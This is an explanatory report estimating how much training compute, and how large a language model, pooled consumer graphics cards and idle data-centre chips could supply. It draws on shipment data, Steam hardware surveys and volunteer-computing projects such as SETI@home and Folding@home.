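# How large an AI model could be trained on pooled volunteer and idle consumer computers

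## What has to be estimated, and in which units

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a file of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train the model by running huge amounts of text through it and adjusting the parameters slightly after each portion. The leading companies do this on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in purpose-built data centres. The graphics cards in gaming computers and the chips in small data centres and former cryptocurrency-mining rigs can do the same arithmetic more slowly. Much of that hardware is idle for much of the day, and several start-ups and volunteer projects want to connect it over the internet to train models.

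The size of the largest model that pooled consumer computers could train matters for regulation as well as for engineering. According to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, many proposals for monitoring AI depend on the biggest models coming out of a few large, visible sites. Careful estimates of how much computing power a pool could supply have been slow to appear. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) left the largest possible run to future work and asked for an estimate of the consumer cards and small clusters that could go into one. Epoch AI has since offered rough bounds by analogy with volunteer science projects and Bitcoin mining. An estimate built up from the hardware first needs some definitions.

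### How training works, and why it happens in one building

Training software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It feeds the model a batch of tokens, compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and calculates which way to nudge each parameter to improve the guesses. The full list of nudges is the gradient. A model with 10 billion parameters has a gradient of 10 billion numbers, one per parameter. The software applies the nudges, takes the next batch and repeats. DeepSeek-V3, an open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. With batches of 63 million tokens, that comes to about 235,000 rounds.

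A single chip would need centuries for this, so developers split the work among many chips. In the method called data parallelism, they keep many copies of the model on different groups of chips, give each copy its own share of the batch, and average the gradients before any copy moves on. The averaging is the weak point because every copy has to wait for it in every round. Very fast cables connect the chips inside a data centre, so the wait there is short.

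Over a home connection, communication would take up almost all of the training time. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second as a typical home upload speed and calculates that one exchange for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size would last about eight days. Training would require 235,000 exchanges, which would take some 5,000 years. A business line would also be too slow. At 10 gigabits per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second, chips could exchange the gradients of a model of about 560 million parameters in under a second, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, but DeepSeek-V3 is about 1,200 times larger.

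These figures assume the ordinary method, in which machines exchange data after every batch. In low-communication training, each machine works alone for many steps before sending a compressed update, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to several hundred. This reduction is why an internet pool is worth estimating seriously.

### Whose machines are in the pool

Pooled compute means computers that many separate owners lend or rent out to work on one job over the ordinary internet. The hardware ranges from consumer graphics cards in homes to idle chips in small data centres. The home cards, which their owners may volunteer or rent out, are usually one to a machine, with little memory and a slow upload speed. The data-centre chips might belong to a university cluster between projects or a small cloud firm with unsold hours. They are often the same chips that the large companies use, with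 several to a machine and a business internet connection. Each machine, or each group of machines on one fast local network, counts as a single node in the pool. A pool of a thousand nodes with eight data-centre chips each has roughly a hundred times the computing power of a pool of a thousand gaming computers, although both have the same number of nodes.

Press reports also use "decentralised training" to mean one company linking its own large sites. Epoch AI has sketched a large-scale version in which 23 data centres beside American gas power plants would share a single training run over 4,800 km of dedicated fibre and draw 10 gigawatts in total. Each link would carry 6 petabits per second, 100 million times the home upload speed above. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build. Smaller versions already exist. Google trained Gemini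 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

That arrangement uses no idle or borrowed machines, so its success is no evidence that gaming cards can do the same. Kryś and colleagues want policymakers to call a company's linked sites "distributed" and community pools "decentralised". The distinction is useful, but their definition of "decentralised" also requires that no central body coordinate the run, and they concede that no training protocol has fully achieved this. Who coordinates the run matters little for an estimate of model size. The estimate depends on what connects the machines and on who owns them, since ownership determines how many are available.

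### The units

The work in a training run is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers with a fractional part. Training runs take so many FLOP that the totals are written in powers of ten, where 1e22 means a 1 followed by 22 zeros. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. FLOP and FLOP/s are often confused in careless writing about AI, but they differ in the same way as litres and litres per second. One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second.

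A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits (zeros and ones) it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less precise but reduces storage and work, and developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 and increasingly to 8. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that became the industry's standard measure, performs about 1,000 TFLOP/s at 16 bits and about 2,000 at 8. These are "dense" figures. Manufacturers also advertise a "sparse" figure twice as high, for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but ordinary training does not reach it.

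An H100-equivalent is a unit for expressing the computing power of other hardware as a number of H100s. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's. Other precisions also work, as long as both rates use the same one. For example, a gaming card that performs 70 TFLOP/s at 16 bits, roughly the rating of Nvidia's RTX 3090 from 2020, counts as 0.07 of an H100 at the same precision, so about 14 such cards equal one H100. Dividing the card's 16-bit rate by the H100's 8-bit rate would raise that number to 28 and understate the card's computing power by half.

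Chips don't run at peak speed for long, because they have to wait for data from memory or for other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak FLOP/s that goes into useful training work. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives a range of around 30 to 50% for large runs. A pool of volunteer and idle consumer computers is unlikely to exceed the low end of that range.

### The estimate

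With these units, the compute that a pool can put into one run is a chain of multiplications:

Training compute = cards in existence × participation rate × availability × peak FLOP/s per card × utilisation × seconds ÷ distribution penalty

The estimate mainly uses the standard method of calculating a training run's compute from its hardware. Epoch AI illustrates this method with ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI image model that took 2,500 chip-days to train on Nvidia V100s. At 125 TFLOP/s per chip, 30% utilisation and 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP.

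Estimates for a pool need three more terms. The participation rate is the share of owners of suitable hardware who join. Availability is the share of the day for which a participating machine is switched on, idle and connected. The distribution penalty is the factor by which a scattered run needs more FLOP than a single-site run to reach the same quality, because machines that work alone for long stretches develop diverging copies of the model and some of their work cancels out. When the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024, machines computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. To avoid counting the same loss twice, those 7 minutes are counted under utilisation, and the penalty covers only the poorer learning that results from exchanging updates so rarely.

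Compute then has to become a model size. When a model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the corrections costs twice as much again, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

This leaves a choice, since the same compute can train a big model on little text or a small model on a lot. Researchers at Google DeepMind found in 2022 that the best result for a fixed budget comes at about 20 tokens per parameter, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. The size that satisfies the rule is the compute-optimal size. Putting 20 × parameters in place of tokens gives compute = 120 × parameters², and therefore:

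Parameters = √(training compute ÷ 120)

A small case shows the whole chain at work. Suppose 1,000 cards have already joined a pool, so that the first two terms multiply to 1,000. Each card has a peak of 70 TFLOP/s and is available half the time, and utilisation is 30%. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. That length is realistic: Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, at 90 to 100 days. The product is

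1,000 × 0.5 × 70e12 × 0.3 × 8.64e6 ≈ 9e22 FLOP

before the penalty. Divide by 120, take the square root, and the compute-optimal model has about 27 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens.

The penalty depends on the method and the number of nodes. Epoch AI's naive extrapolation for 10,000 nodes is a factor of 6. At that penalty, the small pool's 9e22 FLOP would be equivalent to 1.5e22, and the model would shrink to 11 billion parameters. Because model size grows with the square root of compute, a sixfold loss of compute shrinks the model by a factor of only about 2.5, while doubling its size takes four times the cards. The square root also makes the estimate of model size much less sensitive to errors than the estimate of compute. If participation, availability and utilisation were each too high by a factor of three, the compute estimate would be too high by a factor of 27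 and the parameter count by a factor of about 5.

The formula gives the best model size for a compute budget, but developers often choose a different size. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or 100 tokens per parameter. The formula's best size for its 6e22 FLOP of training compute is 22 billion parameters. A smaller model takes less compute to run after training, and it needs less memory, which matters a lot in a pool.

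Parameter counts also mislead when a model is a "mixture of experts", which has many specialised blocks but uses only a few of them for each token. Only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high. It is safest to read a parameter count given without further comment as the size of a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

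### Yardsticks

The table puts 9e22 FLOP in context by comparing it with five well-known training runs. The last column gives the number of 70 TFLOP/s cards needed to match each run's compute in 100 days under the small case's assumptions, before any penalty.

| Model and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Where the figure comes from | Cards to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 3.3e24 | Active parameters × tokens × 6 | 36,000 |
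| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1e25 (estimate) | Epoch AI, from hardware and duration | 230,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 3.8e25 | Epoch AI, from parameters and tokens | 420,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6e25 (estimate) | Unconfirmed outside estimate | 730,000 |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5e26 (estimate) | Epoch AI, from statements by xAI | 5.5 million |

Some of these numbers are more certain than others. DeepSeek and Meta, the maker of Llama, published the inputs to the calculation, so anyone can repeat it. For GPT-4, Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware. In its guide, Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as the example of its least certain class of estimates, where the true value may be 31 times higher or lower, but in its list of the largest models it rates the same figure as somewhat more certain.

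The estimate for GPT-5 is even less certain. OpenAI has published no figure, and Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes only that GPT-5 very likely took less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25, slightly below the table's figure for GPT-5. If that ranking is right, at least one of the two figures must be wrong, which is unsurprising given how uncertain they are.

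The estimate for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, rests on 246 million hours of H100 time, which Epoch AI inferred from public statements that it calls "often vague". Dividing the estimated 5e26 FLOP by those hours implies a utilisation of 57% if xAI trained at 16 bits and 29% if it trained at 8. Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts for as much as a 16-bit one. The totals therefore do not reflect the disadvantage of a pool of older cards that lack fast 8-bit arithmetic.

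The five models are only reference points. Lee calculates that by December 2025 one Microsoft data centre near Atlanta could have completed about 70 training runs of GPT-4's size in the time the original took. Equal compute also doesn't mean equal ability. Developers now put much more effort into post-training, the stage after the main pass through the text, in which a model practises on problems and learns from scored answers. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the reasoning methods introduced in 2024 let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the compute needed before. A pool that matched GPT-4's training FLOP and used current methods should therefore produce a better model than GPT-4, but one still far behind the best of 2026. All the figures cover only the final training run. The experiments that lead up to it can take more compute than the run itself, and a pool would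 need machines for those too.

The closed models of 2026 have no published estimate of comparable standing. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Extrapolating from Grok 4 at that rate gives 2.5e27 FLOP for a run one year later, but this is not a measurement of any model. Informal guesses for the largest models of early 2026 cluster around 1e27 FLOP and rest on assumed numbers of chips. The current frontier is therefore probably two to five times Grok 4's training compute, and the 1,000-card pool falls short of that frontier by a factor of 10,000 or more.

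## Counting the world's consumer and idle graphics cards

To close a 10,000-fold gap just by adding cards, the small pool would need at least ten million of them instead of a thousand. No manufacturer publishes the number of cards in existence, which is the first term in the formula, and nobody else appears to have made the count that Kryś and colleagues asked for in 2025. The number has to be estimated indirectly, from either what the world spends on graphics chips or how many cards manufacturers ship.

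### Starting from the money

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) estimates that GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips on graphics cards) and TPUs (AI chips that Google designs for itself) had a combined capacity of 3.98e21 FLOP/s at the start of 2023, with a low estimate of 1.41e21 and a high estimate of 7.77e21. For each past year, AI Impacts multiplied world spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought and the share of that year's chips still working. It then summed the years and added the TPUs.

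All three inputs are uncertain. The spending figures come from public summaries of market reports whose methods are paywalled, and they cover only 2017 to 2022, so AI Impacts extended trend lines to fill in the other years. The figures also seem to include revenue from graphics circuits built into phones and laptops. For FLOP/s per dollar, AI Impacts used a published price trend at 32-bit precision, but developers train at a different precision. It had little evidence beyond anecdotes about how long chips last. The central case assumes an average of six years. The low case assumes three years, based on a study of GPUs in a supercomputer, and the high case assumes that every GPU since 2010 still works.

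AI Impacts checked its result against PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, whose training would have taken about 0.01% of the world's capacity for 64 days. This is a weak test, because a total ten times smaller would have given 0.1%, which would have seemed just as plausible. In December 2024 AI Impacts added a warning that its figures probably reflect maximum performance and that it had not considered typical performance. An estimate of pooled capacity can still use these figures if it then reduces them for utilisation, and does so only once.

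AI Impacts' worldwide estimate for early 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. Google's TPUs made up less than 1% of that total, but by the end of 2025 Google alone owned roughly five million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That is about 5e21 FLOP/s at 16 bits, more than AI Impacts' figure for the whole world. The estimate also combines home cards with data-centre chips, and the two cannot be separated.

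### Starting from shipments

Counting discrete graphics cards avoids both problems. A discrete card is a separate board with its own memory. Most computers have only integrated graphics, a small section of the main processor that uses the computer's ordinary memory and is almost useless for training.

Manufacturers shipped 103 million discrete desktop graphics cards from the start of 2024 through the second quarter of 2026. Gadget Review's *Nvidia Claims 94% of Desktop GPU Sales* quotes totals from Peddie's market research firm of 34.7 million in 2024 and 44.28 million in 2025. Peddie reported another 11.8 million in the first quarter of 2026 (*Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*, 2026) and 12.5 million in the second (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, 2026).

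Roughly 100 million cards are less than about two and a half years old, so the world's full stock is larger, and its size depends on how long people keep their cards. Sales were weaker for a while before 2024. TechPowerUp reports sales of 18.2 million discrete desktop cards in the first half of 2024, up 46% on a year earlier, which implies about 12.5 million in the first half of 2023. If manufacturers shipped 30 million a year in the eighteen months before 2024, they have shipped about 150 million in the past four years. If cards last six years, as AI Impacts assumed, and manufacturers shipped 35 to 40 million a year before 2024, the stock is about 230 million.

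Peddie's own forecasts fall between these two. *Global add-in board market* (2025) forecast an installed base of 152 million cards in 2029. Three quarterly reports later, the forecast was 193 million in 2030. Neither figure is an estimate of today's stock, but they suggest that a count in the middle hundreds of millions would be far too high.

The age of the cards in use suggests that many last longer than four years. The games shop Steam (2026) surveys a sample of its users' computers every month, and in September 2026, 1.3% of them still had a GTX 1060, which Nvidia launched in 2016. About 45% of the Nvidia desktop cards in the survey belonged to generations older than the RTX 40 series of late 2022. Some of those cards are newer than their designs because Nvidia kept selling older models, but a four-year cut-off probably still leaves out tens of millions of working cards. These would be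 the slowest cards, and 80 million of them at 25 TFLOP/s each would add about a third to the central total below.

Former mining cards need no separate line. Manufacturers shipped them as ordinary graphics cards, so any that still work are already in these figures.

### How fast the cards are

The table lists rates for some of the most common desktop cards in the September survey, with three expensive models at the bottom for comparison. The rates are rounded from Nvidia's specifications.

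| Desktop card | Share of surveyed machines | Dense 16-bit rate (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5070 | 5.9% | 62 | 12 |
| RTX 5060 | 4.2% | 38 | 8 |
| RTX 5060 Ti | 3.9% | 47 | 8 or 16 |
| RTX 4060 | 3.7% | 30 | 8 |
| RTX 3060 | 3.5% | 25 | 8 or 12 |
| RTX 3050 | 2.8% | 18 | 6 or 8 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.65% | 165 | 24 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.4% | 210 | 32 |
| RTX 3090 | 0.3% | 71 | 24 |

These are the rates of the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once and do most of the computation in training. Nvidia's gaming cards reach the top 16-bit speed in their specifications only when they also add up the products in 16 bits. Training normally needs the sums in 32 bits to stay accurate, which halves the speed, so the table uses the halved figures.

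The desktop RTX cards in the September list average 53 TFLOP/s, weighted by share. Including Nvidia's older GTX cards, which have no tensor cores and reach perhaps 6 TFLOP/s, lowers the average to 45. Adding AMD's desktop cards, which are in about 9% of the surveyed machines, would change it by only a few TFLOP/s.

In the September survey, though, the share of users with Steam set to simplified Chinese jumped by 7.4 percentage points in a month, and the share with an RTX 5070 rose by 2.3 points. By November the simplified Chinese share had fallen back to 21.9% and the RTX 5070 share to 3.7%, according to IT之家's *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results. People don't buy and discard cards that fast. The sample changed, probably because it included many more machines in China than usual.

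This hardly affects the average. The same calculation with the January 2026 survey by Steam (2026), which predates the jump, gives 51 TFLOP/s for the RTX cards and 41 TFLOP/s when the GTX cards are included. Steam users are also gamers, who tend to own better cards than office workers, so 40 TFLOP/s is a reasonable central figure for all cards.

Prices suggest that this figure may be too low for recent cards. Manufacturers shipped 12.0 million cards in the third quarter of 2025 and the market was worth $8.8 billion, according to Peddie, which works out to $733 a card. That is close to the launch price of an RTX 5070 Ti, which does 88 TFLOP/s. This is only a rough indication, because a small number of workstation cards at several thousand dollars each raise the average, and list prices have been a poor guide to what people pay.

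Peddie's count excludes laptops. In the September survey, 13% of machines had an Nvidia laptop chip, against 49% with a desktop RTX card. Since the laptop chips are slower, including them would add perhaps 10 to 15% to the computing power. Laptops also overheat under steady load, and their owners carry them around, so the totals here leave them out.

### How much memory they have

A training run can use only cards with enough memory to hold all or part of the model, along with the working data for training it. Steam publishes the share of cards with each memory size, but its figures have been erratic since early 2026. The table is cumulative, so each column includes the cards in the columns to its right.

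| Steam survey | At least 8 GB | At least 12 GB | At least 16 GB | At least 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 67% | 30% | 11% | 2.8% |
| September 2026 | 80% | 50% | 37% | 7.4% |
| November 2026 | 75% or more | 40% or more | 19% or more | 2.3% or more |

The last row is a minimum because it covers only machines with exactly 8, 12, 16 or 24 GB. Steam (2025), the survey from a year earlier, found that 8.1% of machines had exactly 16 GB. That share was 27.2% in September 2026 and 17.1% in November.

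The spread of new mid-range cards, which IT之家 credits for the latest shift, can't explain it, because no stock of cards this size changes by nine percentage points in a month. Valve, the company behind Steam, has admitted that its software misread the memory of some cards (PC Gamer, *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*, 2026). It also changed the survey so that a machine with two graphics chips is now listed under the one with more memory. When 16 GB first reached the top of the list, HotHardware also suspected a quirk of the survey, because cheap older cards dominate Steam.

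The survey's own list of cards shows that its September memory figures for 16 GB and for 24 GB or more are far too high. Desktop models that come with 16 GB, including those also sold in an 8 GB version, add up to about 15% of machines, but the memory table gives 27%. Models with 24 GB or more add up to just under 2%, compared with 7.4% in the table. November's figures for both sizes are much closer to the totals from the card list.

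About three quarters of the surveyed machines appear to have at least 8 GB of graphics memory, about two fifths have 12 GB or more, and somewhat under a fifth have 16 GB or more. Only 2 to 3% have 24 GB or more. These shares include machines with only integrated graphics, so the shares among discrete cards are somewhat higher.

Cards with 24 GB or more make up about 3% of the desktop cards in the Steam survey but provide around 8% of the computing power. In a world stock of 150 million cards, there would be about four million of them, with the computing power of roughly half a million H100s. These estimates may be too high, since enthusiasts are over-represented on Steam.

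### The total

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long cards stay in use | 2.5 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Working desktop cards | 100 million | 150 million | 230 million |
| Average dense 16-bit rate per card | 30 TFLOP/s | 40 TFLOP/s | 50 TFLOP/s |
| Total peak rate | 3e21 FLOP/s | 6e21 FLOP/s | 1.15e22 FLOP/s |
| H100-equivalents at 16 bits | 3 million | 6 million | 11.5 million |

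The low rate is that of an RTX 4060, assuming that most cards outside the Steam survey are cheap. The high rate is roughly the average of the desktop RTX cards on Steam. The two outer columns are less likely than they look, because one combines a short card life with a low rate and the other a long life with a high rate. If people replace their cards quickly, the ones still in use are new and fast, and if they keep them for six years, many are old and slow.

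The round figure of 100 million cards at 40 TFLOP/s each gives 4e21 FLOP/s, or four million H100-equivalents, which is in the lower part of the range. Gaming cards made since 2020 are half as fast at 32 bits, so the central total at that precision would be about 3e21 FLOP/s, which is within AI Impacts' range for early 2023. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because the two counts cover different years and different kinds of chip.

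The central estimate is fifteen times the ten million cards needed to close the gap. Millions of people own these cards and bought them for other purposes, mostly games. The estimate counts the cards they own and does not yet adjust for how many owners would participate or how often their cards would be available.

### The data-centre stock

Epoch AI's count for data centres covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It excludes gaming cards, so it doesn't overlap with the count of consumer cards. By the end of 2025, these companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI puts the uncertainty on most of its sales estimates at about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. It calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit rates, while the table above uses 16-bit rates, but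 this usually makes little difference to such comparisons.

All the world's desktop gaming cards therefore have around 30% of the computing power of the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, and the percentage is falling. The AI stock tripled during 2025, from about 7 million H100-equivalents, which was not much more than the gaming cards' total. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026, which would have taken the AI stock past 40 million by late summer. Gaming cards are getting faster too, but 48 million new ones a year, at perhaps 55 TFLOP/s each, add fewer than 3 million H100-equivalents, even before subtracting discarded cards.

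Part of the data-centre stock could also join a pool. Epoch AI found that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Even with a margin for error, the three had fewer than 4 million in total, some 20 to 30% of the chips in operation. The AI laboratories inside Google and Meta used perhaps another 15%. That leaves more than 8 million H100-equivalents used by others, more than the central estimate for gaming cards.

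Very little of this computing power is unused. About half of what Google devotes to machine learning goes to its cloud business, which rents out much of it and uses the rest to run Google's own models for business customers. Google and Meta also need huge numbers of chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Epoch AI doesn't fully break down the remainder, but says it probably includes chips used by smaller developers of language models, by companies that run freely available models for customers, and for work on images, biology and robotics.

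Rental prices support this. The hourly price of a data-centre GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which would be unlikely if millions of chips were idle. When xAI had a large block of spare capacity, its competitor Anthropic agreed to rent it. The deal covers the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year.

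Some chips are idle because they haven't been installed yet. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, but only 12 million if they take six. The rest were in transit or in unfinished data centres, so nobody could lend them to a pool.

A pool might get only the unsold hours and the gaps between projects. Epoch AI gives no figure for this idle time, but it could add a lot of computing power because each chip is so fast. If 1% of the 8 million H100-equivalents outside the big five were free, that would be 80,000, equal in computing power to two million average gaming cards.

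### How counts go wrong

Most of the much larger estimates in circulation contain one of a few errors. FAR Labs, a start-up that wants to pay people for the use of their graphics cards, hopes to draw on "3 billion idle GPUs", a number that HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* repeats without a source. That number must include integrated graphics. TechPowerUp reports that manufacturers shipped just over 251 million GPUs of all kinds in 2024, of which 34.7 million were desktop cards. At 251 million a year, 3 billion idle GPUs would be twelve years of shipments, with every chip still working and none in use. It is also twenty times the central estimate of desktop cards. An ordinary integrated chip does around 1 TFLOP/s, so a pool would need about 40 of them to replace one average card, each with its own internet connection. FAR Labs plans to run finished models rather than train new ones, which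 is easier for weak machines but doesn't make the count more accurate.

Mixing precisions causes subtler errors. Dividing AI Impacts' estimate of 3.98e21 FLOP/s by the H100's 16-bit rate gives 4 million H100-equivalents worldwide in early 2023, while dividing it by the H100's ordinary 32-bit rate of 67 TFLOP/s gives 59 million. The second figure is more misleading, even though the estimate is also in 32-bit operations, because 32-bit rates are a poor guide to training speed. An RTX 4090 looks faster than an H100 at 32 bits, with 83 TFLOP/s, but it has about a sixth of the H100's speed at 16 bits with the tensor cores that training relies on. Matching the precision therefore helps only if people train at that precision. AI Impacts' total can't be converted exactly to 16 bits, because the gain from tensor cores ranges from nothing on old gaming cards to a factor of sixteen on some data-centre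 chips.

Advertised speeds are even more misleading. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5070 at 988 trillion AI operations per second, sixteen times the 62 in the table. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers accounts for a factor of four. Quoting the sparse rate doubles the figure, and adding up the results at low precision doubles it again. Multiplying the advertised speed by 150 million cards and dividing by the H100's dense 16-bit rate would give the equivalent of almost 150 million H100s.

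A June 2026 post put the combined power of home PCs at 1.25 to 2.5 exaFLOP/s and wrongly equated this with more than a million H100s. An exaFLOP/s is 1e18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so the correct equivalent is 1,250 to 2,500 H100s, and the post was off by a factor of at least 400. Even at 64-bit precision, where an H100 reaches only 34 TFLOP/s without its tensor cores, 2.5 exaFLOP/s equals about 74,000 H100s. A million H100s is actually a modest figure for all existing gaming cards, since even the low estimate is three times higher. The post's exaFLOP/s figure is too small for the world's stock by a factor of more than a thousand.

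## How many owners volunteer: SETI@home, BOINC and Folding@home

About 150 million desktop graphics cards are in use. The next term in the formula is the participation rate, the share of their owners who would join a pool. The best evidence comes from volunteer computing, in which people let a research project run calculations on their machines for free. The first large scientific projects began in 1999 and 2000, and their records cover long quiet periods and one very large surge during the COVID-19 pandemic.

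### Sign-ups and active machines

A team at the University of California, Berkeley, launched SETI@home in May 1999 to search radio telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. Its servers cut the recordings into small pieces, and each volunteer's computer analysed one piece at a time and sent back a list of possible signals. Gensyn's *GPT@home*, an essay by a start-up that wants to train AI models on other people's hardware, says the project had more than 5 million participants at its peak. That number probably includes everyone who had ever signed up. According to *SETI@home* (2025), a paper by the project's team, active participants peaked at about one million, during roughly a year of worldwide media coverage after the launch.

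Later figures differ in the same way. In February 2007 the project had just under 600,000 participants with more than 1.3 million computers, according to *Astrophysics in 2006* (2007), a review of the year's research. The team's own paper lists only 350,000 active computers for 2006. By 2020, when the project stopped sending out work, 140,000 computers were still active.

SETI@home's computing power grew while its number of machines fell. *HEP@Home*, an early paper on volunteer computing for particle physics, reports that SETI@home had 60 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) from about a million computers. In 2020 its 140,000 computers delivered 600 teraFLOP/s, about 70 times as much per machine. Graphics processors did 86% of the work on Windows computers. A training pool would depend on them even more, so the number of graphics cards matters more than the number of people.

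Figures for delivered computing power are less reliable than counts of machines. *Status of the UC-Berkeley SETI Efforts* (2011) claims an average of 3,500 teraFLOP/s, almost six times the team's later figure for 2020. The later paper puts the project's lifetime total at about 6e23 operations. A steady rise from 100 teraFLOP/s in 2006 to 600 in 2020 would have produced less than a third of that, so either the rate was much higher in some years or the team counted operations in different ways. Even the full 6e23 operations, performed over 21 years, are less than a fifth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

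In 2005 SETI@home moved to BOINC, a free platform on which any research group can run a volunteer project. In *BOINC* (2019), David Anderson, who led the platform's development at Berkeley, counted about 700,000 active devices across some 30 projects in December 2018. The devices contained 560,000 GPUs and together delivered an average of 93 petaFLOP/s.

That average was about 4% of the combined peak speed of 700,000 current home computers. Anderson gives the peak speed of one such computer, including its GPU, as 3 teraFLOP/s, which makes the combined peak 2,100 petaFLOP/s. Some of the gap arose because volunteers' devices weren't always available. Anderson puts availability at about 60% for desktop computers and 40% for mobile devices. Many of the machines were also slower than a current model, and GPUs running scientific programs usually reach a much smaller share of their peak speed than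 CPUs do.

### Folding@home and the pandemic

Folding@home simulates how proteins fold and change shape, which helps researchers understand diseases and look for drugs. Vijay Pande's laboratory at Stanford University launched it in October 2000, and more than 40,000 people actively contributed in about the first year, according to *Folding@Home and Genome@Home* (2009). A version for Sony's PlayStation 3 later brought in 15 million users, Inter Press Service reports, but Sony ended it in 2012. By January 2020 the project was down to 30,000 users.

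In February 2020 the project began simulating proteins of the new coronavirus and asked the public for help. *Folding@home* (Voelz, Pande and Bowman, 2023) reports that active users grew from about 30,000 to over a million in the next month. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports the same growth in devices, but in just under three months. The slower account fits better with TweakTown's report that the project had more than 400,000 volunteers in the second half of March.

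The project's published computing power rose from 470 petaFLOP/s to about 1.5 exaFLOP/s (1,500 petaFLOP/s) on 25 March and 2.43 exaFLOP/s in mid-April. Strait (2020), writing in June for the university that hosts the project, reported over 4 million computers and a hundredfold increase in volunteers. The 4 million, like SETI@home's 5 million, is probably the number that had ever joined.

The new machines overloaded the project's servers until several technology companies helped move part of the work to the cloud, according to Voelz and his co-authors. By mid-April volunteers were sending back about 6 terabytes of results an hour, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined*. Staff had to spend some of their time moving data off the servers to make room for more, instead of setting up new simulations. The director, Greg Bowman,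 also promised volunteers more work for their GPUs, which suggests that some cards were waiting for tasks. SETI@home had a similar but smaller problem after its launch, when volunteers overwhelmed its first three desktop computers and filled the research centre's internet connection.

It is much less clear how quickly the pandemic volunteers left. The project's two papers describe the growth but don't give the number of active machines a year later. Zimmerman and colleagues plot cumulative users, which cannot fall when people leave. The best substitute is data from SETI@home, where the number of active computers fell by about 6% a year between 2006 and 2020, after a steeper decline from the peak of a million participants. At those rates, few volunteers would leave during a 100-day training run. However, the slow decline was among people who had already stayed for years, and people who joined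 during the first weeks of a pandemic may have left much sooner.

### What the 2.43 exaFLOP/s measured

Folding@home could not measure its computing power directly, because a volunteer's machine contacted the servers only when it collected a task and when it returned the result, up to a few days later. Instead, the project counted the processors of each type and multiplied by an assumed speed for that type. This estimate depends on how long a machine counts as active after its last contact and on what counts as one operation.

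The project's public statistics counted every processor that had returned a result within the last 50 days. Its table for 25 March 2020, which AnandTech reproduced, lists 436,000 GPUs and 594,000 CPUs. The total is just over a million, so if the project counted its "million devices" this way, a home computer with a graphics card appears twice. The same table puts total computing power at 768 petaFLOP/s in "native" operations and 1,555 in "x86-equivalent" operations, and the project announced the x86-equivalent figure.

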